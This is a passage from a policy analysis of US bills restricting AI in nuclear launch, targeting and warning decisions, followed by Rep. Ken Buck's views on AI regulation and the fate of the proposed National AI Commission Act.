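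Gillibrand's bill also offers a way to regulate AI used for warning and advice without banning it. Before the military deployed a "high-consequence" application, a senior official would have to confirm that it had passed realistic testing and legal review and had fallback procedures. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a new category of such applications, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. A named person or chain of people would be accountable for each application. They would need training in how it fails, enough information to understand its main recommendations where technically feasible, and the "practical ability" to override it. These conditions come much closer to meaningful control than requiring only a person's signature, but no statute can give a president more time during an attack.

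The bill's drafting has two problems. Its definition of "high-consequence" mentions any use relating to nuclear command and control, but its list of applications that the secretary must designate includes only nuclear targeting and launch. The secretary might therefore be able to leave out warning software. The list also sets up an approval process for the nuclear uses that a later section forbids. The flat prohibition should prevail, but Congress ought to remove the contradiction.

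Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to say the legislation would prohibit military AI when an under secretary could approve high-consequence uses. That criticism is fair for warning systems but not for nuclear targeting and launch, where the bill gives the under secretary no power to waive the ban. González also asked what penalties officials would face. H.R. 2894 had an advantage here because the Antideficiency Act provides criminal penalties for officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available, though prosecutions are extremely rare.

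The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA for fiscal year 2027 largely follows a third proposal, from the Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would forbid the defense secretary to use autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". This wording closes the gap in H.R. 2894 for software that fires at a preselected list of targets, because such software still decides when to launch.

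The Coons-Reed bill allows exceptions only where "another statute" provides them, which matches Buck's view that an administration should have to come to Congress. But the ban does not cover target selection, and it is unclear whether it covers advice. A lawyer could argue that a program recommending a launch is used "for the decision" and is therefore banned, or that the decision is only the president's final choice and the program is allowed. The bill would also require testing of military AI in general, but it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which might include warning software.

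| Measure | Binding? | Launch | Targeting | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2894 (2023) | Would have been, through a funding prohibition | Barred for autonomous weapons systems without meaningful human control | Barred for the same systems | Not covered |
| Section 1638 (enacted 2024) | No, a statement of policy | People should act to carry out a president's decision | Not mentioned | Favors careful use in early warning |
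| Slotkin, S. 4113 (2026) | Would be | Barred | Not in her office's list of bans | Not in her office's list of bans |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 (2026) | Would be | Barred | Barred | Approval and testing rules, if the secretary designates the use |
| Senate committee's FY2027 NDAA text | Would be | AI barred from the decision | Not barred | No explicit ban; general testing rules may apply |

Gillibrand's bill is the broadest, and the Coons-Reed wording is the clearest on who or what may decide to launch. A law that combined that wording with her rules for high-consequence uses would largely answer the objection that H.R. 2894 was too narrow.

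### The launch ban in the 2027 defense bill

The Senate committee's launch ban has gone further than the 2023 bill did. No Republican senator cosponsored Markey's version, but in June 2026 the committee's Republican majority accepted the AI provisions into the main text of its NDAA. Slotkin had told NOTUS that inclusion there would mean the provisions had bipartisan support. Liang noted that Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck had sought the same prohibition in 2023. The committee's text extends the Coons-Reed ban to cover decisions to detonate a nuclear weapon as well as decisions to launch one.

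The committee approved the bill, S. 4784, by 18 to 9 on June 10. All nine opponents were Democrats, including Senators Gillibrand and Slotkin. Slotkin's office said she voted no because of the $1.15 trillion budget and the war in Iran, and counted the AI limits among her achievements in the bill.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would instruct the Pentagon to update its own directive on autonomous weapons and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but it would leave more of the decisions to the department. That would encourage a better policy without much limiting an administration's power to change it later.

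Senate leaders moved to take up S. 4784 in June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*) and again on July 27 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong AI limits in the final law (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

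The launch ban was therefore still a proposal in late October. To become law, it has to stay in the final version of the NDAA. If Congress does not finish the NDAA before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the ban will expire, as H.R. 2894 did two years earlier.

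## Buck's wider view of AI regulation and the National AI Commission Act

On June 20, 2023, eight weeks after the nuclear bill, Buck joined Lieu and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, to introduce the National AI Commission Act. It would have created a temporary panel of 20 experts to advise Congress on how to regulate AI. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a companion bill. Buck had wanted Congress to ban AI nuclear launches right away but to take advice before regulating AI as a whole.

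### What Buck wanted from AI regulation

Buck said in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023) that AI offered "tremendous opportunity for individuals and our economy" but might also endanger national security. Two days after the announcement, he and Lieu spoke at Georgetown's law school. The law firm Mintz reported in *The National AI Commission Act* (2023) that Buck said the United States led the world in AI and had to stay ahead. He thought that companies would work out how to innovate and that lawmakers only had to make sure the results didn't "infringe on our rights".

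Buck's years of antitrust work shaped the rest of his thinking on AI regulation. He told The Durango Herald that government had failed to oversee Big Tech while "two or three giants" grew enormously rich and stifled innovation. To avoid a repeat, he wanted "five or six major generative AI competitors" (makers of systems like ChatGPT), according to FedScoop's *Reps. Buck and Lieu*.

Buck also opposed putting one agency in charge of AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested to Congress that a new federal agency license large AI models. Buck told FedScoop that a single agency would be "too easy to be captured by an outside group" and that he preferred to spread oversight across the government. Licensing could also have protected leading companies by making it expensive for new ones to enter the market, though Buck did not make that argument in the interview.

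Google, like Buck, wanted existing agencies to share oversight of AI, while Microsoft and OpenAI favored a single regulator. Dividing oversight among agencies does not necessarily prevent regulatory capture, since companies can also capture an agency that oversees only their industry.

In 2023, Buck was open to borrowing "salvageable items" from the European Union's draft AI Act, the voluntary guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He complained that the White House plan contained "some woke items" that Republicans would reject. Lieu strongly supported that plan because he worried about AI that discriminates, such as facial recognition that is less accurate for people with darker skin.

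Buck still wanted regulation after he left Congress. He told Axios (2024) in April of that year that AI legislation was "very important" and that Congress should not repeat its mistakes with the internet.

### The proposed commission

The *National AI Commission Act* (H.R. 4223, U.S. Congress, 2023) would have split the commission's 20 seats evenly between the parties. The most senior Republican and Democrat in each chamber would each have appointed three commissioners. The president would have appointed the other eight, choosing four from lists supplied by the opposing party's leaders in Congress.

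Each commissioner needed a background in at least one of four fields:

- computer science or AI
- civil society, including civil liberties, ethics and the creative community
- industry and workforce
- government, including national security

No field could supply a majority of the members.

The commission would first review how federal agencies divided oversight of AI and whether they were able to carry it out. It would then recommend any new government structures and consider whether one could oversee powerful general-purpose systems. It would also develop rules based on risk, sorting uses of AI into unacceptable, high or limited, and minimal risk. Mintz pointed out that the European Union's AI Act took the same approach. The bill called for "binding" rules, but the commission could only propose them, and Congress would have had to pass them.

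The bill gave the president and congressional leaders 45 days after enactment to choose the commission's members. An interim report, with any urgent proposals, would be due within six months of the last appointment. The final report would be due six months later and a follow-up within another year, after which the commission would close. Federal agencies would have to give the commission information on request, but it would have no subpoena power. If an AI company refused to hand over documents, the commission could only notify congressional committees and investigators.

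Some of these terms did not fit what Buck said he wanted. He told Fox News, in *GOP Rep. Ken Buck discusses push for new AI commission*, that Congress should pass the bill quickly but "take our time in putting the commission together". The bill allowed about six weeks to form it. He also wanted the commission to last long enough to see the results of new laws, because he thought Congress's mistake with the internet was not revisiting its decisions every year. Under the bill, Congress would have had only a year between the final report and the follow-up to pass a law and see how it worked.

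More surprisingly, given Buck's interests, the bill never mentions competition. He may have expected the commissioners to raise it themselves. He told FedScoop that he wanted experts from the Bull Moose Project and American Compass, two conservative groups more open than most to government intervention in markets.

### Why Buck and Lieu wanted advice first

Lieu, who has a computer science degree, thought Congress did not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it. If it tried to do so immediately, he said at Georgetown, "I'm not sure we could even define it." His bill on police use of facial recognition had taken him and his staff more than two years to write. He argued that Congress could not do that for every use of AI, so the country needed a dedicated agency, like the Food and Drug Administration for medicines. *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023) concedes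 that Congress would not create one in a single step. He proposed starting with a commission that would recommend how to set it up.

When Lieu introduced the bill five months later, it called only for "any governmental structures that may be needed". That change probably allowed Buck to sign on, since he opposed the agency Lieu wanted. Both men said at Georgetown that they had left the question open on purpose.

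Buck was concerned about Congress's lack of time. Lawmakers were busy with other policy issues and with partisan fights over investigations of Donald Trump and Hunter Biden, according to Politico's *House push to break up Silicon Valley giants is over, for now*. Buck wanted people with "the time and focus" to think about AI carefully. He thought Congress was already behind but did not want it to rush, telling Fox News that "Congress is intended to act slow."

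Buck wanted Congress to pass the nuclear bill without waiting for a commission, which seems to contradict this. Lieu addressed the point in The Washington Post's *Lawmakers propose 'blue-ribbon' AI commission* (2023), saying it would be prudent to hold off on "overarching legislation" but that Congress could meanwhile act in "discrete areas" such as national security. The commission bill opened with a similar statement that it should not stop Congress from passing other AI laws before the reports came out.

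Buck does not seem to have explained the difference, but there are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. A mistaken rule for the whole AI industry could hold back useful products or protect the largest companies. A ban on machine launches carried much less risk because it matched existing Pentagon policy. It would also restrict only the government, which may have made it easier for a conservative to support without further study.

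Experts had already studied the nuclear question for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021. Buck and Lieu were therefore taking the same approach to nuclear weapons as to wider AI regulation, with expert advice coming before legislation.

The two bills are compatible in principle, but the nuclear bill would have benefited from more expert advice. Military lawyers and weapons specialists could have pointed out its gaps on preselected targets and warning systems in a few weeks of hearings, without a two-year commission.

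### Support for the commission

The bill appealed to groups that usually disagree about regulation. Rep. Ted Lieu's office published statements from several of them. Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade group, praised lawmakers for trying to understand AI "before considering how it might be regulated". He hoped the commission would involve the industry in its work. Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also welcomed the plan to gather information first. Its president, Matt Schruers, said any later rules should not slow innovation by American companies (CCIA, 2023).

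Consumer and safety groups hoped the commission would lead to much more regulation. Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted a response from the whole government and perhaps a new agency. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, compared the dangers of increasingly powerful AI to those of nuclear weapons and pandemics. He called a "centralized authority" over advanced systems a critical step, but Buck opposed a single regulator.

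Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, valued the commission's independence. He thought it could find a path between no regulation and rules that "excessively favor incumbents". Buck had a similar concern.

These groups could all support the bill because it put off the decisions they disagreed about. Michael Karanicolas, who directed a technology law institute at UCLA, also supported it but said that "the real test" would be what the commission found. Those findings would have disappointed at least some of the bill's supporters.

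### Delay and duplication

The obvious objection to a commission was that Congress would use it as an excuse to wait. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, was already pressing for concrete AI rules, though Mintz thought his approach and the commission could complement each other. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who supported the bill, said Congress had to act on AI "today" and saw the commission as a way to plan for the following decade. Buck told Politico that he was not trying to delay more meaningful action.

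Others were already doing similar work. The US Chamber of Commerce had set up its own bipartisan AI commission and sent the final report to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). Michael Bennet, who had beaten Buck in the 2010 Senate race, proposed a task force on the federal government's use of AI. R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) grouped his bill with Buck and Lieu's as efforts to study AI before taking further action.

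The strongest competition came from Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. The day after Buck and Lieu introduced their bill, he announced a series of forums where experts would help senators prepare AI legislation. Lieu replied that this "sounds like a commission to me".

The charge of duplication was only partly fair. The 2021 commission had dealt with national security, a business lobby had sponsored the Chamber's study, and Bennet's task force would have looked at the government's own AI. None of them had the job of writing a general regulatory plan for Congress. Schumer's forums came closer, but they depended on one party's leader, and senators held them in private. Lieu wanted the public to see which advice Congress had received and why.

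### What happened to the bill

The House sent H.R. 4223 to its Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists no later action. Ten members cosponsored it, five from each party. Two of the Republicans, Zachary Nunn and Marcus Molinaro, also supported the nuclear bill. As of July 2023, Mintz had seen no sign that House leaders backed the commission. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

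By then a House task force on AI had done some of the same work. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed it in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair and Lieu was co-chair. Don Beyer, the third original sponsor of the nuclear bill, was a member, but Buck, who resigned from Congress in March 2024, was not. The task force consulted more than 100 experts and published 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024, according to Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024).

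The task force was closer to Buck's position on a single AI regulator than to Lieu's original proposal. It recommended "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", Fox News reported, in which agencies such as health and financial regulators would each handle AI in their own fields. The main reason for this approach, which the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank that opposed a national AI regulator, had given a year and a half earlier, is that harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in health care.

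The task force did less to address Buck's main concern, competition. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, was surprised that it had left antitrust and competition policy to an appendix on subjects for future study (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The task force acknowledged that small AI companies struggle against large ones, but its recommendations for small businesses dealt with training, access to resources and the burden of complying with rules (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*). None of these would stop a dominant company from buying its rivals, which had been Buck's complaint about Big Tech.

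The task force consisted of politicians who consulted experts, whereas the proposed commission would have put experts in charge. The task force covered many subjects but did not produce the comprehensive regulatory plan that H.R. 4223 called for. It also differed from the commission in duration, because its work ended with its report, leaving nobody to update it.

Lieu (2025) wrote in June 2025 that the task force had not discussed general-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because they "weren't really a thing yet". He asked the House to replace the task force with a select committee that could hold public hearings and question witnesses under oath. If Congress had enacted the commission bill at the end of 2023, the commission's follow-up report would have been due around February 2026, late enough to cover agents.

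Still, a commission might not have changed much. Congress received detailed bipartisan advice from the task force and acted on little of it. In 2026 Lieu said, in remarks posted by his office, that he could not name "a single law passed this term by House Republican leadership" with guardrails on AI. That was a slight exaggeration, because in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But that law was much narrower than the general framework Buck and Lieu had in mind. The fear that a commission would delay such a framework now looks misplaced, since Congress did not pass one anyway. Buck was probably right that lawmakers lacked time and focus, but they also disagreed with each other, and expert advice could not resolve that.

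Other AI commissions have since been formed or proposed. Lieu now helps lead a House Democratic commission on AI, which in June 2026 rejected a draft national AI law from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Miami Herald. In April 2026, Obernolte introduced a bill to create a bipartisan commission of experts and lawmakers on how AI is changing the economy (Ripon Advance's *New AI commission would be established under Obernolte's bill*).
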